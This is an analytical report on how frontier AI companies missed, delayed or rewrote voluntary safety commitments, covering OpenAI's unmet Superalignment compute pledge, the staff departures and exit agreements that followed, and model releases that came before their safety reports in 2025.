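# What happened when frontier AI developers weakened their safety commitments

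## What the companies promised and what would count as a cost

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 they have made public promises about safety: how they will test their models, what safeguards they will apply, how much they will spend on safety research and, in a few cases, when they will stop. Governments asked for some of these promises and the companies volunteered others, but none was legally binding at first. Several developers have since missed a promise, met it late or rewritten it to require less. Any of these counts as weakening a commitment.

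Reactions to a weakened commitment matter because little else enforces a voluntary promise. If researchers resign, customers cancel or legislators step in when a developer backs down, the promise binds the developer to some degree, but otherwise the developer can drop it whenever it wants.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

OpenAI made the earliest of the main promises, which is also the easiest to measure, on 5 July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged to devote 20% of the computing power ("compute") it had secured by then to the problem over four years.

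The same month the White House obtained a broader set of promises from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple in July 2024. There were eight commitments:

- red-teaming, which means attacking one's own model to find out what harm it can do, with both staff and outsiders taking part
- sharing information about risks with governments and other companies
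- guarding unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model
- rewarding outsiders who report flaws
- helping people recognise AI-generated content
- publishing what each model can and cannot do
- research on risks to society
- putting AI to work on large social problems

According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended to keep all these commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

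Anthropic then published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), effective 19 September 2023. The RSP is a safety framework, meaning a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it applies when it finds them. Anthropic aimed it at catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths caused directly by a model, and sorted safeguards into tiers called AI Safety Levels, with higher tiers for more dangerous models. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said that perhaps the policy's most notable feature was its commitment to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

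In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government first published them on 21 May as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and added organisations that agreed later in an update of 7 February 2025. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds above which it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds, according to the text preserved in the policy archive AGORA (2024). Each company sets its own thresholds, though the text calls for input from "trusted actors" such as its home government.

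### Missed, late and rewritten promises

A developer can miss a promise, keep it late, or rewrite it before having to act on it. Half a dozen people familiar with OpenAI's new team told Fortune (2024) that the company never gave the team the compute it had promised. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published the model card, which reports how a company tested a model and what risks it found, some weeks later, after it would have been most useful. Anthropic rewrote a promise in February 2026, when it removed the pause commitment from its RSP before having to act on it.

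People can usually agree that a promise was missed or late, even if they argue about the excuses, but they disagree about whether rewriting a promise is a failure at all. The companies had reserved the right to revise. Anthropic (2023) described the first RSP as a framework that "will evolve over time", and the company has revised it often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, is version 3.4. The Seoul signatories also allowed themselves to change their approaches as the science changes, provided they publicly explain each change and the reasons for it. That clause covers every numbered paragraph, including the one with the promise to stop.

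There is a decent case for letting companies revise their safety commitments. Nobody in 2023 knew how to measure most of the dangers, and a company that finds it drew a threshold in the wrong place ought to move it. But a promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company, which is also when the company has the most reason to decide that its old threshold was wrong. An outsider who reads the new text cannot tell whether the company was correcting a mistake or avoiding that harm to itself.

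Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, ran into this problem when they compared successive versions of two companies' frameworks. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" to a statement that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind's second framework gave a figure for one danger, AI that speeds up AI research, using twice the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The third replaced that figure with "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and replaced the named councils that would review decisions with an "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, though they acknowledge that a company may tighten its internal practice while loosening its public wording.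 They treat Anthropic's removal of the pause commitment differently because Anthropic published its reasoning at length.

That meets the standard the companies set for themselves in Seoul, but it doesn't settle whether the revision was good. Even if a company carefully explains why it now promises less, people who relied on the earlier promise lose some of the assurance it gave them.

### Audience costs

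Political scientists call the penalty a leader suffers for backing down in public an *audience cost*. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models an international crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader decides, moment by moment, whether to attack, back down or escalate. In the model, the audience cost of backing down rises the longer the public confrontation has gone on. This is dangerous for the leader, but it also makes the leader's threats more credible, because someone who would lose a great deal by retreating is less likely to be bluffing.

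The same reasoning applies to promises about AI. In October 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, listed public commitments to test AI models as a way for a company or government to "tie its hands", because it gives up little by making the commitment but stands to lose a lot by breaking it. CSET contrasts this with a sunk cost, such as money already spent on testing facilities, which the company or government bears whether or not anyone is watching. Most of the promises of 2023 and 2024 were hand-tying commitments, so they were credible only if somebody would penalize the company for breaking them.

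A company will be penalized for weakening a safety commitment only if an audience notices the change, objects to it, and can act on it. Any of these conditions may not be met.

It is hard to tell whether a company has broken a safety commitment. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that it had met them. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. But a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company may have guarded its weights well without disclosing it, perhaps for good security reasons, and neither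 the White House nor the companies set up a way to check. Vague wording adds to the difficulty. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. They conclude that when commitments are this loose, it is often hard to determine whether a company has kept them.

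Evidence from international politics gives little reason to expect audiences to punish a broken commitment. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) examined crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any leaders who had been punished at home for an empty threat. Leaders mostly avoided clear commitments and kept loopholes that let them say later that the threat had never covered this case, or that some milder step had fulfilled it. The public also cared more about whether the policy was good than about whether it matched what the leader had said before. In the few cases where the public did punish a leader for failing to carry out a threat, it had wanted the hard line all along.

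If AI companies' audiences behave the same way, the people who punish a company for weakening a safeguard will mostly be those who already cared about it, and everyone else will judge the new policy on its merits or ignore it. This is a guess from a distant field. Customers can cancel a subscription on their own, while citizens need millions of others to agree before they can punish a president. But a company won't notice one cancellation, so customers also have to act in large numbers to punish it.

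Some audiences are much more able to act than others. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a stricter idea of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, in which a competent body must be able to see what an organisation does, make it justify itself, and impose consequences if the justification is unsatisfactory. No such body enforced the White House commitments, which carried no penalties. The remaining pressure on a company came from particular groups that could withhold something it needed, such as their labour, money or political goodwill.

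### What counts as a measurable cost

Criticism alone is a weak sanction, because a company can live with a hostile article, an open letter or a poor mark on a scorecard for years. It may still lead to something worse. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public assessment particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or their dealings with regulators. If so, the harm should eventually appear as staff leaving, recruits declining to join, or rules the company doesn't want. Opinion polls fall somewhere between criticism and these harms, since they can show that people disapprove, but that disapproval doesn't by itself harm the company.

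A measurable cost is a counted or recorded loss of staff, users, revenue or valuation, or a fine or new legal duty. Showing that weakening a commitment caused such a cost requires knowing who reacted, which measure would reflect their reaction, where that measure stood beforehand, and what else happened around the same time.

| Audience | Loss that would show | Other things that move the same figure |
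|---|---|---|
| Staff | More resignations than usual; safety posts that stay empty | Offers from rivals, quarrels among executives, a chance to sell shares |
| Users | Cancelled subscriptions, fewer installs | New models, price changes, outages, unrelated scandals |
| Business and government customers | Lost contracts, lower revenue | Product quality, procurement rules, political disputes |
| Investors | Lower valuation, dearer capital | The mood of the whole market, revenue growth |
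| Lawmakers | Fines, new legal duties | Accidents, elections, bills already under way |

Most casual claims about whether dropping a commitment cost a developer revenue get the baseline wrong, and they err in both directions. Suppose a developer's revenue has been growing by 10% a month and grows by 8% in the month after it drops a commitment. Its defenders can point to record revenue and say that customers didn't care, but the company earned about 2% less that month than it would have on the old trend. If a rival also released a better model that month, though, the shortfall may have nothing to do with the commitment. The annual run rates that AI companies often quote, usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, are far too coarse to separate the two explanations.

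A legal duty is hard to call a punishment for one company's retreat if it also binds any company that kept its word. California's SB-53, for instance, allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own published framework. This is a real loss of freedom for companies that could once ignore their own policies without penalty, but the law applies to every large frontier developer.

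An audience may be reacting to a company's new policy rather than to the broken promise. Fearon separated the penalty for conceding an issue from the extra penalty for having publicly said one wouldn't, and only the second is an audience cost in the strict sense. A safety researcher who resigns after a company cuts her team's resources might have resigned even if the company had never promised any. People who leave sometimes explain why, which helps. When they don't, the best available comparison is with a developer that adopted the same policy but had promised nothing, and there are so few frontier developers that a close match is unlikely.

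### When no cost shows

A flat line on a chart doesn't show that nobody minded the change. Some people who would have minded may never have heard about it, since companies rarely issue a press release when they replace "would" with "may" in a policy document. Others know and object but have no better option. A business that has built its product on one developer's model must pay to switch, and the rival's commitments may be no stronger.

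Some losses leave no record. A company can count the researchers who resign but not those who decide not to apply. A legislator who trusts a company's assurances a little less may vote differently two years later on a bill with no obvious connection to the broken promise.

The cases are also a skewed sample. Snyder and Borghard, drawing on the political scientist Kenneth Schultz, describe this problem in international crises, where leaders who expect severe punishment for a bluff don't bluff, so nobody observes the largest audience costs. The same can happen at AI developers. If an executive proposes abandoning a commitment and colleagues reply that half the safety team would walk out, the company may well keep the commitment, and no outsider will learn that the threat of a walkout worked. The public record shows the weakenings that went ahead, presumably in many cases because the company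 expected to get away with them.

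## 2023 to 2024: OpenAI's unmet compute pledge and the departures that followed

In July 2023, OpenAI wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. The pledge left open how much compute the company had to provide and when.

The words "secured to date" make the pledge a fixed amount, presumably a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI owned or had contracted for by July 2023. That amount becomes a smaller share of the company's total as it buys more chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had secured 100 units. It would then have to provide 20 units, or 5 a year if it spread them evenly over the four years of the pledge. If the company used 100 units in the first year and tripled its use every year after that, those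 5 units would be 5% of the first year's total, 1.7% of the second, 0.6% of the third and 0.2% of the fourth. OpenAI would have kept its promise by devoting 0.5% of the 4,000 units it used over the four years to the problem.

That is only one way to read the pledge. A person familiar with the team told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, the Fortune article that first reported the shortfall, that OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the 20%. The team didn't know whether to expect 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. With the same invented numbers, the readings come out like this:

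| Reading | Share of total, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Units over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units, spread evenly | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 |
| 20 units, with 17 of them in the last year | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 20 |
| A fifth of the 2023 capacity, every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 |
| A fifth of everything, every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 |

Under the most generous reading of the pledge, the researchers would get forty times as much compute as under the least generous. Many people understood it to mean something close to the generous reading. The South China Morning Post presented the project as taking a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. Jan Leike, who led the new team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating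 ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). That was true of 20% of compute, but the pledge, read literally, could mean much less.

### What the team received

According to the half-dozen people who spoke to Kahn in May 2024, OpenAI set each team's compute budget every quarter, and the Superalignment team's share was far below what its members expected. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, extra chips for projects that came up between budget meetings, but the sources said the company routinely refused the team's requests. They said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. The team published one paper, in December 2023, on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage blocked its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond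 to Kahn.

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that the team got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, according to four people who had worked on it or closely with it. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the passage.

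All the people who described the shortfall in these two reports are anonymous, and some of the New Yorker's four may have been among Fortune's six, so they can't be counted as ten separate witnesses. More importantly, the 1–2% figure doesn't prove that OpenAI fell behind on the pledge as written. In the invented example, an even pace means 5% of the total in the first year, and 1–2% would be well short of that. But if the company had already tripled its compute by the time those people made their estimate, 1.7% of the larger total would be on schedule. OpenAI also has until July 2027 to use the compute it pledged.

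What OpenAI's executives reportedly said and did is better evidence that the company wasn't simply leaving the compute for later. When Leike complained to Murati, according to the New Yorker, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she had meant to catch up in the fourth year, she could have told him so. The company also turned down specific requests from researchers who had work ready to run, then closed the team ten months into a four-year plan. By April 2026 it was hard to see who would use the remaining compute. Tech Brew reports that when the New Yorker asked to speak to people at OpenAI who worked on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing."

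There is good evidence that OpenAI didn't give the team what its members had reason to expect, and that at least one senior executive had no plan to. The evidence doesn't prove that OpenAI has broken its literal promise, and only the company's own accounts could settle that.

### The resignations of 2024

Sutskever announced in mid-May 2024 that he was leaving, and Leike resigned the same week. On 17 May, Leike wrote on X that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He added that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that its research was getting harder to do. OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and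 moving them elsewhere in the company.

More people left over the summer. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, said that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could do most economically valuable work. By late August about 16 were left. The article names eight people who left after Sutskever and Leike: OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu. Schulman and Leike, the former head of OpenAI's alignment work, both moved to Anthropic, a direct competitor.

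Kokotajlo's estimate is uncertain because he had already left himself and the total depends on whom he counted as a safety researcher. It is unlikely to be wildly wrong, since the named leavers, including him, already come to eleven. The fourteen departures he estimated are also a lot for a group of thirty. If a fifth of such a group would leave in an ordinary year (a guess, but not a low one), about four would have gone by late August.

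The departures are the clearest measurable loss in the episode, but the pledge had also benefited OpenAI before it went unmet. Leike told the New Yorker that the plan for the team, with its promised compute, had been "a pretty effective retention tool". The announcement also invited machine learning researchers to apply, even if they had never worked on alignment. Without the pledge, some of the people who left in 2024 might have left in 2023 or never joined. To that extent, OpenAI got a year of their work by promising compute it didn't provide, and its net loss is smaller than the number of departures suggests.

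### The board crisis and other reasons to leave

In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the firing and told Altman the news. The staff rebelled, Altman soon returned, and Sutskever lost his seat. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever never went back to work and did not help direct the team after Thanksgiving. His resignation in May therefore formally ended a six-month absence, and is weak evidence that he was angry about compute. His farewell post expressed confidence that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial".

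The crisis may also have caused the compute shortage. Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's problems got worse after the crisis, and the team had lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. If they are right, the fight over who ran the company reduced the team's compute and damaged its members' trust in management, and some researchers would have left even with all the chips they wanted. But another source told Kahn that the team had been short of compute from the start. In that case, OpenAI was already failing to deliver the promised compute while Sutskever was still in favour, and the crisis can't be the whole explanation.

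Kokotajlo's own reasons for leaving relate more to the crisis, and none depends on the 20% compute pledge. He told Goldman that his doubts had begun before the crisis, but that the removal of three board members focused on AGI safety "sort of sealed the deal". He described a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research on risks, and said that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was fit to publish. He couldn't speak for everyone who had left, but suspected that they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He described the departures as individual decisions rather than an organised protest: "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up."

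Leike resigned in the week that OpenAI announced GPT-4o, its new flagship model, and some employees said that the company had squeezed safety testing to meet the launch date. His complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" fits the dispute over testing at least as well as the one over the compute budget. The turnover also extended beyond safety researchers. By August Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and an ally of Altman, was on extended leave, and Murati left before the end of the year and began building her own start-up.

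OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Brockman, explained the change in priorities differently. They replied to Leike that they wanted rigorous testing of the models they were building, with close feedback between tests and development, and they put much less weight on theoretical work about future systems. This is a defensible research strategy. Many prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, thought fears that AI threatened humanity were overblown, so they had no reason to mind if OpenAI spent less on the problem. Leike clearly disagreed, but in the posts that Fortune quoted, he objects to the company's priorities and the shortage of compute without mentioning the compute pledge.

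Leike himself cited compute, so it is reasonable to say the shortage contributed to at least one important resignation and probably to others on his team. It is impossible to tell from the departing employees' statements how much the broken promise itself contributed to the departures, beyond the effect of the policy that broke it.

### Exit agreements that kept former staff quiet

Until May 2024, many people who left OpenAI were not free to explain why. The company asked departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them to criticise it for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. BW People's *OpenAI Ends Non-Disparagement Clause For Employees* reports that the terms dated from at least 2019 and gave people about a week to sign. Anyone who refused, as Kokotajlo did, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the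 stake in the company they already owned. This equity was probably worth millions of dollars, according to the Vox report of 17 May quoted by Willison (2024).

These terms distort any count of dissent. A researcher who left in 2022 or 2023 without public comment may have been content, or may have been protecting most of their savings. Several of the people who told Kahn about the compute shortage stayed anonymous because they feared losing their equity. The burst of criticism in the summer of 2024 also can't be read as a sudden change of mood, since some of the critics had older complaints they had not voiced.

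OpenAI backed down within a week of Vox publishing the terms. In a post on 18 May, reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the clause and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". Vox then published company documents bearing his signature that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. His claim not to have known is therefore harder to believe, though he may have signed them without reading them. On 22 May he and other executives took questions from staff about the contract, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

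The next day OpenAI sent former employees a memo promising not to cancel their equity whether they had signed or not. "We're incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now," a spokesperson told CNBC. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI removed the wording from its standard exit contract and released most former staff from their promise not to criticise the company. It kept the clause only where the promise was mutual.

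OpenAI never reversed itself on compute as it did on the exit contract, probably because the contract was easier for outsiders to check and more people stood to lose from it. Reporters had the contract and could quote it. It also threatened the money of every employee, including those with no interest in superintelligence. The compute pledge could be read four ways, only insiders knew the figures, and the shortfall affected a team of about 25.

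Employees, now freer to speak, asked for more freedom. On 4 June, current and former staff from frontier AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in which they asked AI companies to stop using confidentiality agreements to prevent staff from warning regulators and the public about risks. Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, later attached the letter to his Senate testimony. In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements had been illegal.

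### The senators' letter and OpenAI's reply

On 22 July 2024 Brian Schatz and four other senators sent Altman twelve questions in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024). They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was devoting. They cited the original announcement and Kahn's article.

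The senators inadvertently misstated OpenAI's pledge when they asked about it. They left out "secured to date", which made the pledge sound much larger, and replaced superintelligence alignment with "AI safety", which made it much easier to keep.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered on 31 July that OpenAI would keep its promise to give 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over several years, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported. He wrote in the letter that the 20% applied to compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that the company had always meant it for safety work across the company rather than for one team. Altman said much the same on X. A user there objected in a draft correction, preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024), that OpenAI had promised the compute specifically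 to the effort led by Sutskever and Leike.

Kwon had a point about the team. In its announcement, OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but added that it expected many teams to contribute. Readers could easily miss this if they read only the opening paragraph, where OpenAI introduces the team and dedicates the compute "to this effort" in a single sentence.

He had no such support for widening the purpose. The announcement dedicated the compute to solving superintelligence alignment within four years, and it described the new team's work as additional to OpenAI's existing work on making products like ChatGPT safer. In 2024, after people accused OpenAI of not keeping the promise, the company described the same 20% as compute for safety in general, while telling the Senate that nothing had changed. The new wording made the promise easier to keep, because a company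 that sells a chatbot has to do some safety work anyway. Suppose OpenAI owed 20 of the 100 invented units and already spent 12 on stopping its products from producing abuse or malware. Under the 2024 wording it could count those 12 and owe only 8 more, whereas it still owed all 20 under the 2023 wording.

Two more letters from Congress followed within days, but neither asked about the 20% compute pledge. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, asked on 1 August for OpenAI's revised employment agreements, records of employees who had asked to disclose information to the authorities, and a list of any investigations by the Securities and Exchange Commission. On 8 August Warren and Trahan (2024), a Democratic senator and a Democratic congresswoman, asked how many reports OpenAI's new staff hotline had received, who could overrule a safety review, and how the company handled Altman's outside investments.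 They had clearly read Kwon's letter, because they cite it on other matters, namely the hotline, the employee handbook and the approval of new models.

OpenAI's exit agreements may have broken securities law, which gave lawmakers grounds to act, but ignoring the compute pledge entirely would have broken no law. ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe* noted at the time that new legislation was unlikely because Washington was turning to the 2024 election.

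In May, after dissolving the Superalignment team, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman and could only make recommendations. In September it removed Altman from the committee, made the committee independent under Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and gave it authority to delay a model's launch until safety concerns were dealt with, Fortune reported. Delaying a launch can cost the company money, so this was a real concession if the committee is willing to use the power. OpenAI presented the change as part of improving how it releases models, and it may have been a response to the summer's criticism in general, but it did not give researchers the additional chips they had wanted.

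### Hiring and investment after the departures

The departures would have hurt OpenAI less if it could easily replace the people it lost. The appointments reported that summer were mostly of executives: Sarah Friar as chief financial officer, Kevin Weil as chief product officer and Irina Kofman, from Meta, to run strategic initiatives. They fit Kokotajlo's description of a company turning towards products, but they don't show whether good alignment researchers still wanted to work there. Some of those who had stayed moved to other teams, where they could continue similar projects.

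A fair test would compare how many researchers hired in the same year by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still there two years later. It would have to count safety researchers separately, because OpenAI could lose half its AGI safety group with almost no effect on its overall retention rate. If a company had 1,500 employees, for example, fourteen departures would be less than 1% of the staff. The test would also have to account for other differences between the companies. Anthropic was younger and growing fast, and its employees had a financial reason to stay that was unrelated to any company's safety record.

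Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's leaders once took the threat of resignations seriously. The New Yorker describes a scheme from the company's earlier years, known internally as the "countries plan", to get governments to bid against one another for its technology. OpenAI dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. One person who had been appalled by the idea said Altman always seemed to give more weight to the prospect of losing staff than to the risk of provoking a war between great powers. Brockman says he was never serious about the plan, but thezvi finds the reporting that he was serious convincing.

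By 2024 the threat of staff leaving had lost much of its force. OpenAI was a bigger company, and in November 2023 its staff had rebelled in support of Altman against a board more worried about safety. The researchers who resigned in summer 2024 were a minority, and Altman could expect most of their colleagues to stay.

Investors showed no sign of alarm. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $150 billion, 74% more than earlier in 2024, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI responds to US lawmakers' concerns*. That puts the earlier valuation at about $86 billion. The increase rules out a collapse of confidence, but not a smaller effect. If the loss of its safety researchers had reduced the valuation by 5%, for example, it would otherwise have been about $158 billion. Investors may also have approved of OpenAI not meeting its compute pledge, because they were buying a share of future profits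 and chips not used for superintelligence alignment were available for products OpenAI could sell.

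## March to August 2025: models released before their safety reports

Outsiders couldn't measure how much compute OpenAI gave its safety team. A promise to publish a safety report is much easier to check, because anyone can look for the report on the day a company releases a model. In 2025, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI each released an important system without a safety report.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

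Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model on 25 March 2025 and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It published no model card. Within days, the AI newsletter Transformer pointed out that Google's announcement didn't contain the word "safety".

On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day Tulsee Doshi, who runs the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that the card was missing because the release was experimental. According to TIME's later summary of her account, Google releases experimental models in a limited way to collect feedback, and publishes the card, with the results of tests it has already run, when it launches the production version. But days before she spoke,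 Google had given this model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, when it changed the model's label from "experimental" to "preview". PauseAI, which campaigns to pause frontier AI development, says in its timeline *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that the two versions were essentially the same model. The card had only a brief section on safety tests and nothing about outside testers. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager" and saw "a race to the bottom", as Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Google replied that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

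On 28 April Google added 17 pages on specific evaluations. It concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous. It also mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name any until late August, when it told TIME that they included Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. Google said that AISI had received the model only after the March release.

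### Whether Google broke its promises

Critics said that Google had broken its 2023 White House commitments, the G7's voluntary code from later that year, and the 2024 Seoul commitments.

Google promised in the White House text to publish reports "for all new significant model public releases" more powerful than the industry frontier. Google's benchmark claims put Gemini 2.5 Pro within that scope. The reports should include safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing. But the text sets no deadline, and neither does the passage of the G7 code that Nolan and Kahn quote. Google had published a card and detailed evaluations by 28 April, so it is hard to show that it broke the promise as written.

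The literal reading, under which a company may publish a report at any time, defeats the purpose of the promise. The White House text says users should understand the capabilities and limitations of the systems they use, but people used Gemini 2.5 Pro for 34 days before Google published its detailed evaluations. Without a deadline, nobody can ever show that a company broke the promise. Some delay may be sensible, since staff who must finish a report by launch day may rush the tests, but a company with that worry could have promised a report within a month.

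The Seoul text gives critics a slightly better argument about timing. Its signatories promised to implement "current best practices", including public reporting of what a model can do and where people should not use it. By March 2025, according to Transformer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta released cards alongside new models, though OpenAI had recently failed to once. If that was the best practice at the time, Google fell short of it. But the Seoul text doesn't define best practice, and Google could answer that it reported what it had promised to report.

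The first numbered Seoul clause requires companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and Google says it did so. Bankston suspected that Google hadn't finished its assessment, because the first card lacked important results, such as those from attempts to extract bioweapon instructions. If he was right, Google broke the clause; otherwise, it only withheld results it already had. The 34-day gap is consistent with both accounts, and only Google's internal records could show which is true.

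The late delivery to AISI isn't clearly a breach of that clause, though it looks bad. The clause says companies "should" consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves the choice largely to them. The AGORA copy of the text also defines a company's home government as that of the country where it is headquartered, which for Google is the United States, even though DeepMind is in London. The British had a stronger claim under an older agreement. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that four major developers agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit to open their systems to testing before deployment. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give AISI that access.

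Google's conduct is hardest to defend under the eighth clause, in which companies promise to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks. Fortune asked Google whether a government institute had tested the model, and Google didn't answer. The April update gave only part of this explanation, since it mentioned testers without naming them. Google named them 157 days after the release, through a spokesperson talking to a magazine. It could argue that the clause covers its general process rather than each model. It could also cite the seventh clause's exception for sensitive commercial information, but it evidently didn't consider the names very sensitive, since it eventually gave them to a reporter. On any natural reading, Google did not keep this promise during those five months.

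The "experimental" label does little to excuse Google's release, because the White House text covers "public releases", the Seoul text covers deployment, and neither exempts experiments. A month earlier, OpenAI (2025) had released GPT-4.5 as a "research preview" and published its system card at the same time. Google later told TIME that its models undergo checks, including by AISI, "as part of our development process" and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". This defence also depends on the label. AISI received the model after 25 March, so the statement is accurate only if Google was still developing the model while the public used it.

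### Deep Research, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

OpenAI had also released a product before its safety report. On 2 February, it launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, for subscribers to its Pro plan (*Introducing deep research*, 2025). The *Deep Research System Card* (2025) followed 23 days later, on 25 February. Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI began offering the tool on its $20-a-month plan the same day; Pro cost $200. Like Google, OpenAI said it had tested the product before launch and published the results when it widened access. Its first release was narrower than Google's, but the tool ran on an early version of o3, which OpenAI did not release separately until April. An early review, *We're in Deep Research*, objected that the missing card went strongly against the spirit of the White House and Seoul commitments.

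In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and announced that it would not publish a system card. The company argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3, did better on many benchmarks. The wording of the White House and Seoul commitments supports this defence. The White House promise covers only models more powerful than the industry frontier, and the Seoul text defines frontier AI as models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones.

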